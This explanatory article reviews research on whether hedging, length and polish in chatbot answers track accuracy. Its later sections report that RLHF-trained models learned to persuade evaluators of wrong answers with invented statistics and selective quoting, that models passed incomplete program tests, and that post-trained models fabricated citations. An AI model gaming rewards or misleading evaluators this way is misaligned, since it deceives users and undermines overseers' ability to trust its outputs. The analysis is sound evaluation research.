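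A model's usual certainty when it used a phrase on one dataset predicted its certainty on new questions from that dataset with an average error of 0.08 to 0.16 on a 0-to-1 scale, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error was 0.12 to 0.29. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26, so a newer and stronger model can still have this problem.

Liu and Cohan counted "no hedge" as one of the phrases. With it included, the order of the phrases looked much more stable than in the 2025 study, with correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. Without it, the correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B, but barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B (0.77 with it and 0.78 without). For most of the models with published figures, then, whether a model hedges is more informative than which hedge it uses.

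Telling models in a prompt that they have good access to their own uncertainty didn't help. In all four models that Liu and Cohan tried this on, it made the phrases differ less in the certainty they reflected.

These two studies prompted models to hedge and looked mostly at short answers. Their results support treating any hedge as a mild warning of error, but they don't support assuming that "probably" marks a more reliable answer than "possibly" without testing the same model on the same subject.

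### How chatbots word wrong and changing answers

For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the kind of questions the public asks, repeating the same questions every day for ten weeks. They annotated the answers to 22 questions, from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and asylum support. One of the five scoring criteria was transparency, which includes whether the chatbot communicates uncertainty.

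Many answers were accurate, and no model repeated the central piece of misinformation on the more sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave one UK nation's rules as if they applied across the whole UK. Adding "probably" would do little to fix either mistake. The first kind of answer needs a date, and the second needs a qualifier such as "in England". Counting hedges would not detect that either is missing.

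Full Fact also found a handful of clear inconsistencies, including one case in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether. Repeating questions lets a tester detect some errors without an answer key. If a chatbot gives two incompatible answers on different days and the facts haven't changed, at least one is wrong. The tester can then check whether the chatbot hedges more on questions where its answers change. If it doesn't, someone who asks only once can't tell from the wording that the answer is unstable.

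In an earlier Full Fact trial, some wrong answers included specific details. When asked about a video of a fire in Glasgow, ChatGPT incorrectly matched it to footage of a fire in Tel Aviv and named an Israeli outlet, a date and a street. Grok wrongly attributed a remark to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. It corrected that error after a fact check appeared, but then produced the false claim that Mamdani was not the mayor. Full Fact (2026) counted 39 major errors in the first five months.

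That count isn't an error rate, and the questions concerned claims that fact-checkers were already investigating. The trial also accessed the models through developer channels. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and said that when it retested the same claims, its website consistently debunked them. The list of errors can't show whether wrong answers sound more confident than right ones, because that comparison requires the wording of both.

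### What the absence of a hedge tells a reader

If a model hedges rarely, an answer without a hedge can't tell the reader much. Let e be the model's overall error rate, s the share of its answers that contain a hedge, and h the error rate of those answers. Then

error rate of unhedged answers = (e − s × h) / (1 − s)

Suppose a model is wrong 30% of the time and hedges 5% of its answers. Even if every hedged answer is wrong, about 26% of the unhedged ones are wrong too. A reader who sees a hedge in this case can be sure the answer is wrong, but an answer without one is only slightly more likely to be right than the model's average answer.

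Sadi and colleagues tested whether unprompted hedges track errors in five open models: Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super. The models answered 142 factual questions, each in a clear version and a version missing key information. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. But the models hedged only about 17% of their answers, and their overall error rate was about 44%, so an unhedged answer was only about four percentage points less likely to be wrong than the average answer.

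Three-quarters of the wrong answers had no hedge, and the share ranged from 61% for Gemma 4 31B to 83% for Nemotron 3 Super. The three-level wording code predicted error with an AUROC of 0.56.

The incomplete questions are a stricter test, because the model often has to guess what the user means. One was "Of which tribe was this chief?", which doesn't name the chief, Geronimo. The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of these questions and answered the rest. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to clear ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They stated an assumption or pointed out that something was missing in only 5.7% of the answers they attempted.

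The system prompt included an instruction to answer accurately and concisely, which may have discouraged hedging. Running the same questions without the word "concisely" would show how much it affects hedging. Some of the incomplete questions still strongly suggested one answer, so not every reply was a blind guess.

Models also differ greatly in how often they hedge. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), a paper on handling conflicts between sources of knowledge, a Qwen model used no hedge word in 67% of its answers, compared with 29% for a Llama model. For both, accuracy fell as the wording became less certain. A missing hedge therefore can't mean the same thing for every model, and a tester should report how often each model hedges along with its AUROC.

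### Hedges in reasoning text

Doubt can appear in a reasoning trace and disappear from the final answer, so hedges may be more useful in the trace.

Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026), in *SELFDOUBT*, tested this on seven reasoning models and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Their main score is

hedge-to-verify ratio = number of hedges / (number of checking phrases + 1)

Checking phrases include "let me check". A trace with six hedges and two checking phrases scores 2, while one with six hedges and eleven checking phrases scores 0.5, on the assumption that the model has dealt with more of its doubts. Because models express doubt differently, the team built a separate word list for each model from 90 of its traces, without knowing which answers were right.

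The ratio predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.75. Semantic entropy, which needed ten samples per question, scored 0.74, and trace length scored 0.70. Combining the ratio with the model's stated percentage confidence raised the AUROC to 0.79.

Traces without a hedge were the most informative. They made up 25.4% of all traces, and 96.1% of their answers were right, compared with about 80% of all answers. This difference of about 16 points is far larger than the four-point difference for final answers without a hedge.

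Pandey and colleagues reviewed the 54 apparent errors among these traces and judged only 8 to be clear mistakes by the model, which would raise the accuracy from 96.1% to 99.4%. But they report no similar review of the answers marked correct, so the uncorrected figure is safer.

The comparison with final answers is still indirect. Both studies tested gpt-oss-120b, but one used multiple-choice questions and the other used mostly open factual questions, with the model at its lowest reasoning setting. Trace length may also explain part of the result, since shorter traces have less room for hedges. A tester could settle both points by counting hedges in the trace and the final answer for the same questions, then comparing traces of similar length.

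Other work on reasoning text partly supports the link between confident wording and accuracy. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), which studied how models categorise classroom talk, found words such as "might", "could" and "think" more often in incorrect reasoning. But some words that sound like doubt don't reliably show that a model is still reconsidering. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) located the point in each trace where the model had settled on its answer, and found that "wait" and "but" were among the most common sentence openers of their kind both before and after that point.

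The signal also depends on how much of the trace a user can see. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash provided only summaries of their reasoning. For Claude, 53% of the summaries had no hedge, and 98% of the answers with those summaries were right. For Gemini, only 7 of 775 summaries had no hedge, and 4 of the 7 answers were right. A rule based on hedging that works for one model may therefore be useless for another, and it could stop working if a company changes how it summarises the reasoning, even if the model stays the same.

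## How readers and automatic graders respond to length and polish

An answer's length and polish can mislead only a judge who relies on them. The judge may be a reader deciding what to believe, or a person or model whose choices developers use in preference training.

Communication scientists at Radboud University in the Netherlands found that users rated a fluent chatbot that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct answers, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*.

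The two chatbots differ in both fluency and accuracy, so their equal ratings don't show that readers missed the errors. These made-up ratings out of 7 show two ways to get the same result.

| Chatbot | Readers notice errors and like fluency | Readers respond to neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent, correct | 6 | 5 |
| Fluent, false | 5 | 5 |
| Curt, correct | 5 | 5 |
| Curt, false | 4 | 5 |

In the middle column, readers take off a point for errors and add one for fluency. To find out whether fluency hides errors, a tester has to compare how much errors lower the rating in each style. If false statements lower a curt chatbot's rating by one point but a fluent chatbot's by only 0.2, fluency is hiding them.

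A rating of the chatbot also doesn't measure whether readers believe what it wrote. The false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that readers accept as correct, measures this more directly. Testers should report it alongside the share of right answers accepted. Suppose readers accept 40% of wrong answers and 80% of right ones in plain text, but 55% and 95% in polished text. Polish has made them more trusting, but the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 40 points.

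### Assertive wording and missed errors

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether confident wording hides factual errors from raters. Five models wrote summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound either authoritative and knowledgeable or cautious and unfamiliar with the topic. Online raters marked the errors in these outputs, and the researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

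The raters found fewer factual errors than the researchers did. They missed more errors in assertive outputs and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious outputs contained factual errors more often than outputs written without special instructions, but the researchers found the opposite. The cautious outputs tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers found fewer factual errors in outputs that used long words and technical terms, but the raters' estimates of error hardly changed. In this sample, raters relied on a misleading feature and largely ignored one that could have helped them. The researchers' checks are imperfect, though, because they could also see the wording, which may have influenced them.

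Preference training usually relies on an overall judgment instead of a list of errors. Hosking and colleagues therefore had one group of raters score 900 outputs from 1 to 5 for quality and another group mark ten types of error in them. They used a regression to estimate how much each type lowered the quality score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information from the request lowered it much less.

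That could mean that raters don't care much about facts, or that they can't tell when a fact is wrong. Their agreement with one another was 0.94 for refusals but only 0.64 for factual errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect. When error labels are this noisy, a regression tends to underestimate how much real errors matter to people. The distinction matters little for training, because an error that raters don't notice can't lower the score.

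Overall impressions also affected the raters' factual judgments. The researchers sometimes paired an answer to the question with an answer to a different question. Raters marked the off-topic answer as less factual, even though the researchers had told them to judge facts regardless of the question.

Assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, and complexity at 0.53. These correlations don't show that assertive wording caused the higher scores, since better answers may also sound more assertive. The comparison with the researchers' error checks is stronger evidence, but it comes from 2023 models and should be repeated on current ones.

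### When readers notice errors

Readers catch some problems easily. When one of two answers addressed the wrong question, Hosking and colleagues' raters scored it lower more than 97% of the time. They could see that problem by reading the question, but to catch a wrong date, a reader has to know the right one already or look it up.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether prompting people to check a chatbot's answers would help. They had 477 people each ask a chatbot a health question, and it gave a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational.

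Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others were required or allowed to click a button to check the evidence, and the rest had no way to check. The icon alone didn't make people more sceptical. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button, and nearly half of participants did so when clicking was optional.

People who chose to click may have been suspicious already. Comparing everyone who had to click with everyone who had no button would avoid this problem, because neither group chose its condition. Because the answers were all false, we also can't tell whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling truth from falsehood or just more trusting, and finding out would require testing true answers too.

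Confident wording can also make readers trust an answer less. Three students at Aalborg University asked 24 people 20 yes-or-no questions and gave them answers from a chatbot that sounded either sure or unsure. On average, participants rated the confident answers as more credible. But Witten (2025) reports in *How the chatbot earns your Trust* that some became sceptical when the chatbot sounded too sure, especially if it couldn't support its answer. One participant said, "If it was too assertive, I lost trust immediately."

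The experiment had too few participants to show how common this reaction is. It also matters which answers people distrust, because a reader who distrusts every overconfident answer will reject many correct ones. Many participants also checked Google's top result and often trusted it more, even when it matched the chatbot's answer, so their trust depended on the source as well as the wording.

Differences between readers can affect ratings more than length or polish does. *Countering climate misinformation with large language models* (Wang, 2026) reports an experiment in which US adults used ChatGPT to assess claims about climate. Credibility ratings depended mainly on the person. People gave higher ratings if they were younger, had used ChatGPT before, followed climate change or accepted the scientific consensus on it. After Wang accounted for these traits, answers with a more positive tone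 or richer content still had somewhat higher ratings. Testers can reduce the influence of personal traits by showing each person several styles in random order, with different questions for each style.

People may not check the facts even when asked to evaluate answers. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several anonymised models over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted more well-formed but wrong answers. They also confused criteria such as correctness, relevance and consistency. Each round changed the scoring method as well as the tasks, so dense material may not be the only cause. Mixing easy and dense tasks within each round and using the same scoring form throughout would separate the effect of density from that of the scoring method.

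### Language models as judges

Developers often have a language model, instead of a person, choose the better of two answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five such judges on pairs where a fair judge should call a tie. In one set, both answers had the same content, but one used Markdown and the other was plain prose. In another set of 50 pairs, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other without being better. For each set,

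bias = share of pairs where the judge picks the Markdown (or longer) answer − share where it picks the other

A judge with no preference scores 0. A score of 0.76 could mean that the judge picked Markdown 88% of the time and plain prose 12%.

| Judge | Bias towards Markdown | Bias towards length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
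| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

Claude's negative score for length corresponds to a net difference of six verdicts out of 50, which could easily be chance unless nearly all the pairs were ties. The preferences for Markdown are much larger, and a habit of picking the first answer can't explain them because Soumik showed each pair in both orders.

Markdown can make an answer easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a mistake. Soumik had two people judge 30 of the pairs. They preferred Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every automatic judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. Two people are too few to show what readers generally prefer, but the gap suggests that most of these automatic judges overvalue formatting.

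When the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, all five judges picked the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A judge can therefore favour the longer of two equally good answers and still choose sensibly when one answer is incomplete.

Some changes to the procedure increased the judges' agreement with human preferences. The best one had the judge score each answer on set criteria, reason step by step and repeat the comparison with the order swapped. This raised Claude's agreement by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71.0%. But the human raters may have favoured polished answers themselves, so higher agreement doesn't show that a judge relies less on formatting.

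These tests used answers of equal quality. For factual accuracy, a tester also needs pairs with one right and one wrong answer, so that style and correctness can point in opposite directions. A simple measure is

length bias = accuracy when the better answer is longer − accuracy when it is shorter

Length bias can favor either short or long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that, on school mathematics problems, four of five reward models picked the correct solution more often when it was concise than when it was verbose. The fifth was 84% accurate when the correct solution was verbose and 50% accurate, no better than guessing, when it was concise.

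An unbalanced test set can hide this kind of bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers about images tend to pick the more informative answer, which is usually the longer one. In one standard test set, the more informative answer was wrong in only 32% of cases, and the judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers removed cases until that share reached 50%, accuracy fell to just above chance.

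A short calculation shows how strong the preference must be. Let a be the judge's accuracy when the more informative answer is right, and b its accuracy when that answer is wrong. If overall accuracy is 65% on the original set and 52% on the balanced one, then

0.68a + 0.32b = 0.65 and 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.52

This gives a = 88% and b = 16%, so such a judge would pick the more informative answer more than 80% of the time whether or not it was right. Anyone choosing a judge should therefore test it on a set where the longer answer is right half the time, and report a and b separately.

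### Rankings that control for length and formatting

Public leaderboards have a similar problem, because their scores combine what a model wrote with how it looked. On Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two models side by side and vote for one. The site's ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model a strength β and sets

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B)

where σ is the same logistic function as in the DPO loss. If two models are equally strong, each has a 50% chance of winning. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four style features to this formula: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of headers, lists and bold passages.

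P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each z measures how much more of one feature A's answer has than B's. It starts from the proportional difference,

(amount in A − amount in B) / (amount in A + amount in B)

which LMSYS then rescales so that the features can be compared. Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02 on this measure, while answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. Each γ is the weight that voters appear to give a feature.

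The regression finds the values of β and γ that best fit all the votes. It can separate a model's strength from its style because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If longer answers tend to win regardless of which model wrote them, the weight on length rises. The fitted strengths are the style-controlled scores.

LMSYS ran the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

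| Feature | Weight with all four | Weight with formatting only | Weight with length only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 0.267 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | – |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | – |
| Bold passages | 0.019 | 0.056 | – |

Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, and A's answers are always one unit longer on the rescaled measure but have similar formatting. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. Subtracting 0.249 for length leaves 0.156, so if the answers were equally long, we would expect A to win σ(0.156) ≈ 54% of the time. Length accounts for about three-fifths of A's lead in log-odds.

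The weight on lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, so much of the apparent preference for lists is a preference for the longer answers that contain them. Voters also seem to care more about length than formatting, unlike most judges in Soumik's test. But Soumik's longer answers were no better than the short ones, while ordinary longer answers may contain more useful information, so the weight on length may partly reflect the value of that information.

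Small weights can change a model's rank substantially when many models have similar scores. With all four features controlled, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Controlling length alone moved Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while controlling formatting alone moved it to 8th. These results are from August 2024, and voters' tastes and models' writing styles may have changed since.

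Other rankings use similar corrections. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a ranking based on users' choices that controls for loading time as well as length and Markdown. GPT-5 Chat was first on it in September 2025. AlpacaEval, a benchmark with a language model as the judge, controls for length with

tanh(difference in length / standard deviation of those differences)

A 20-token difference counts the same whether the answers have 20 and 40 tokens or 500 and 520. The tanh function limits the result to between −1 and 1, so an enormous difference counts only slightly more than a large one.

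LMSYS warns that its analysis is observational, so it can't establish what caused the votes. A step-by-step explanation, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, and controlling for length may then underrate the model that wrote it. A tester could separate the effects of presentation and content by randomly assigning voters to see the same answer with or without formatting, or with or without padding.

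A style-controlled ranking also doesn't measure factual accuracy. The four features don't include confident wording, so a model that wins votes by sounding sure keeps that advantage. And if voters miss a false claim, adjusting for headings and length doesn't correct their votes.

To measure how much voters penalise errors, a tester could add a fifth feature, the difference in the number of false claims, as counted by a claim checker such as BAFE. If its weight were −0.10 and the weight on length stayed near 0.25, one extra unit of length would offset 2.5 extra units of false claims in the vote. Running the regression separately on assertive and cautious answers would show whether voters penalise the same errors less when the wording is confident.

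## How to tell whether training has made polish misleading

If a developer trains a model on thousands of judgments by raters who missed errors in polished answers, the model may learn to polish its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Polish would then be a less reliable sign of accuracy than it was before training.

The argument that preference training has this effect has four steps, and each needs different evidence.

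1. Raters can judge how an answer looks more easily than whether it is true. A tester can check this by comparing raters' verdicts with those of people who have researched the facts.
2. The reward model learns the raters' preferences, including their mistakes. To check this, a tester can give it pairs in which the better-looking answer is the less accurate one.
3. Training raises the reward in whatever way is easiest, and appearance is often easier to improve than accuracy. Checking this means measuring both at intervals during training.
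4. Appearance therefore improves faster than accuracy, and wrong answers become harder to recognise. This requires a comparison of the same model before and after training.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) similarly argues that annotators often prefer fluent, confident answers, that the reward model learns this preference, and that training then shifts the model towards detailed fabrication. The reasoning is plausible, but any step could fail in practice.

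There is decent evidence that raters miss more factual errors when the wording is assertive, and that reward models are biased too. *One Bias After Another* reports that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and agreeing with the user, and that they favoured the styles of particular models. Training can exploit biases like these, but how much it does depends on what else the model could improve.

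Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0.3 points for a polished one. At the start, 60% of the language model's answers are correct and 40% are polished. Training can raise the polished share to 95%, since layout requires no new knowledge, but it can't raise the correct share above 62%, because the model lacks the necessary facts.

gain from accuracy = (0.62 − 0.60) × 1 = 0.02

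gain from polish = (0.95 − 0.40) × 0.3 = 0.165

Polish accounts for 89% of the improvement, even though correctness earns more than three times as many points as polish. If the model could reach 90% accuracy, for example by reading a document supplied with the question, accuracy would account for about 65%.

The same example shows how polish can become a worse guide to correctness while the model gets slightly better. Suppose that before training, the model polished half of its right answers and a quarter of its wrong ones, so a polished answer was right 75% of the time. After training, it polishes 95% of both, so a polished answer is right only 62% of the time.

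### The test before and after training

1. Save the model just before preference training and just after it. Starting from the base model, which has only learned to predict text, would mix in the effects of other training.
2. Check that the model has the information it needs to answer correctly, and that the reward model has enough to recognise a right answer.
3. Put the same questions to both versions. Hide from evaluators which version wrote each answer, and don't show anyone the same question twice.
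4. Measure approval and correctness separately. Report the share of right answers accepted, the false positive rate and the evaluators' overall error rate.
5. Calculate the false positive rate on questions that both versions get wrong. Otherwise it could rise simply because training fixed the obvious mistakes and left the subtle ones.
6. Train another copy from the same starting point with a reward for true correctness, and test it in the same way.

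Approval should rise a little if the answers improve. If c is the share of answers that are right, a the share of right answers accepted and f the false positive rate, then

approval = c × a + (1 − c) × f

If evaluators approve 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, raising correctness from 50% to 60% raises approval from 60% to 64%. If approval rises by 14 points instead, the evaluators have become more likely to approve correct answers, wrong answers or both.

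### The founding experiment

Wen, Zhong and colleagues ran most of this test in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models with 7 billion parameters each. Llama-2-7B answered questions about long passages from the QuALITY dataset by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. Deepseek-Coder-7B wrote Python programs for problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges.

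The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built from people's judgments of arguments on this task, and another with a general reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. A pilot study had found that people also checked programs with a few simple tests.

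Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers about passages, and 10 students with Python experience evaluated the programs. They had three minutes per question and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They judged 250 questions per task without knowing whether an answer came from before or after training. Wen and colleagues counted an answer as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident in it, so "unsure" counted as a rejection.

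| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three. On the passages, about half the answers were right both before and after training, but the evaluators' error rate rose, so they had become worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Greater trust in all answers would not explain the rise, because the added mistakes on wrong answers would have been roughly offset by fewer mistakes on right ones. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had guessed at random.

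To see what this does to the value of a reader's approval, suppose right and wrong answers are equally common and readers accept 80% of the right ones. The chance that an accepted answer is right is

0.80 / (0.80 + false positive rate)

With the false positive rates from the first row, this falls from 66% before training to 55% after. Checking answers after training would then be only slightly better than accepting them all. The 80% is too high, because the error rates in that row imply that evaluators accepted only about half of the right answers.

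The evaluators tried at least as hard after the model was trained. They used the full three minutes on passages from both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540). The error rate rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people didn't cause the result.

Wen and colleagues also trained versions with a reward for true correctness and had people judge answers to 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than with the imperfect rewards. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't have to make wrong answers much more convincing. On the passages, the reward didn't depend on the quality of the argument, and evaluators often chose "unsure" because the explanations were poor. On the programs, evaluators became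 more confident and better calibrated.

### A serious problem with the passage results

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined that paper's code and found that the training setup had made it nearly impossible for the model to learn to answer correctly. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, but the code cut them off after 482. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without the passage.

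In a rerun of the original setup with the general reward model, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, which gave it roughly 50% accuracy. It could then earn more reward only by writing arguments that sounded better. This matches the case in the earlier made-up example where accuracy has almost no room to improve.

They then gave both the model and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, which accepts longer inputs, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy and reward both rose during training, with accuracy going from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passage and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the passage accounts for most of the gain. Even then, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, unlike in the original setup.

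A version of the critique of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans* on the forum LessWrong includes a reply from Wen's team. They argue that many developers cut long texts short to save computing power, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates human raters, who have no time to read long sources. They still consider the result an example of unintended deception.

The point about raters is fair, because the argument depends on raters who can't easily check the truth, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the model that has to answer. The passage results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary training where the model has adequate information. They are more relevant when a model without a search tool is asked about an obscure person, since it may not know the answer and a hurried rater won't look it up.

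An important gap in the critique is that Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. At 72% accuracy, the model gives fewer wrong answers, but each could still be harder to spot. Suppose people accept 80% of right answers both before and after training, while the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept, rises from 41% to 65% as it did in the original experiment. An accepted answer would be right about 65% of the time before training and 76% after. Readers would be better off overall, even though they would catch a smaller share of the errors.

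The programming results are less affected. The experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. In the LessWrong version, the critics write that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect. But the reward was based on two simple tests, not human preferences, so the result mainly shows that a model can learn to satisfy an incomplete check.

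### Other objections to the experiment

Both models were small and are now old, and no one has yet repeated the human evaluation on a current model. A stronger model might mislead people less often because it makes fewer mistakes, but its remaining mistakes might be more convincing. An evaluation of recent checkpoints would have to measure both the error rate and how often people accept the errors.

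The time limits also matter. Reading a 5,000-token passage at 250 words a minute takes about 15 minutes, and the evaluators had three. This is reasonably close to preference training, where Wen and colleagues note that people often spend about a minute on each judgment, but it is a poor model of a lawyer or doctor who intends to act on the answer. A tester could show the same answers to people with three, fifteen and sixty minutes and see whether the extra errors disappear.

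The biggest limitation of this evidence about length and polish is that the trained model's wrong answers persuaded people by inventing more believable evidence, quoting the passage selectively and defending one option consistently. Before training, an argument might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. In one case, the trained model backed a wrong answer about open-access publishing with invented statistics, and an evaluator wrote that the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

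Invented statistics are false claims, not polish. Consistent argument is closer to polish, but Wen and colleagues didn't measure how much length, layout or tone contributed to evaluators' mistakes. The wrong programs were less polished after training, with fewer helper functions (named blocks of code that make a program easier to follow) and more complicated control flow. Evaluators therefore relied on simple tests that the programs often passed.

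A rewriting test would separate these causes. An editor could put the trained model's wrong answers into plain, uneven prose without changing any claims, then show both versions to new evaluators. If the false positive rate fell from 65% to 60%, style would explain about 5 of the 24 points that training added.

### Evidence that training amplifies style

An older experiment shows more directly that training can make answers longer. As Wen and colleagues describe it, Singhal and colleagues (2023) trained a language model against a reward model built from upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. The trained model wrote long, lower-quality answers. This supports the idea that training exploits a preference for length, though lower quality doesn't necessarily mean more factual errors.

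*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) compared how often base and post-trained versions of open models fabricate citations. Post-training is everything developers do after the model has learned to predict text, including preference training. The models had 8 to 72 billion parameters, and the 900 questions covered US case law, scientific papers and medicine. Post-trained models fabricated citations at a rate of 56.7%, compared with 4.8% for base models.

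Naboulsi also varied the prompt while leaving each model unchanged. Asking for citations sharply raised fabrication in the post-trained models but not, on average, in the base models. The gap between the two effects was 47.8 points across the original 12 model versions, and 41.5 points after Naboulsi added three more. To check whether longer answers were responsible, Naboulsi used another prompt that asked for a similar length without asking for citations. The request for citations had an effect 28.4 or 12.6 points larger than the request for length, depending on the version of the analysis.

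Naboulsi trained a preference model only on surface features of citations, excluding whether the cited works existed, to see what a careless rater would reward. The model ranked the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A rater who counted references without opening them would therefore tend to favour the models that invented more references.

This fits the argument about preference training but doesn't prove it. Base models aren't trained to follow instructions, so they may fabricate less partly because they don't respond properly to the request. Naboulsi also predicted that post-training would raise fabrication most where fabricating was most tempting, but it didn't. The language model that checked the citations sometimes failed to confirm real works when its web search got worse, so some of the fabrication rates are too high. Naboulsi's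 verdict on reward hacking is "possibly, but not proven".

A better test would train two copies of one model, rewarding one for the number of references it gives and the other for giving references that exist. If only the copy rewarded for quantity invented more sources, the reward would be the likely cause. The warmth-training studies that linked a warm tone to errors don't settle the matter either, because they mostly used rewritten examples instead of human preferences.

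Preference training can also improve accuracy. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, cite evidence that RLHF and DPO reduced some errors, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Raters can recognise many of these errors without research, so the evidence is consistent with the idea that training improves what raters can see.

### When scoring rewards a confident guess

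Kalai and colleagues offer a different explanation for confident errors, one that doesn't require style to mislead raters. Even a grader that catches every error can encourage guessing if it gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" begins its account of factual errors before preference training. A model that learns to predict text can pick up regular patterns such as spelling, but it can't work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. The paper proves, in a simplified setting with error-free data, that a base model's error rate on such facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appears only once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. This assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities broadly match the data.

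Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests discourage it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares this to a multiple-choice exam, where a blank answer scores zero but a guess might be right. Even a random guess at a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, scores better on average than a blank. Of ten widely used benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

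A penalty for wrong answers changes this. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model with probability p of being right can expect a guess to earn

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Guessing is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means

p > L / (1 + L)

To make the model answer only when it is more than t confident, set t = L / (1 + L) and solve for L:

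L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence needed to answer (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) | Expected score of a guess with a 60% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 |

The 2025 paper gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile at any confidence above 67%. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, uses 3.

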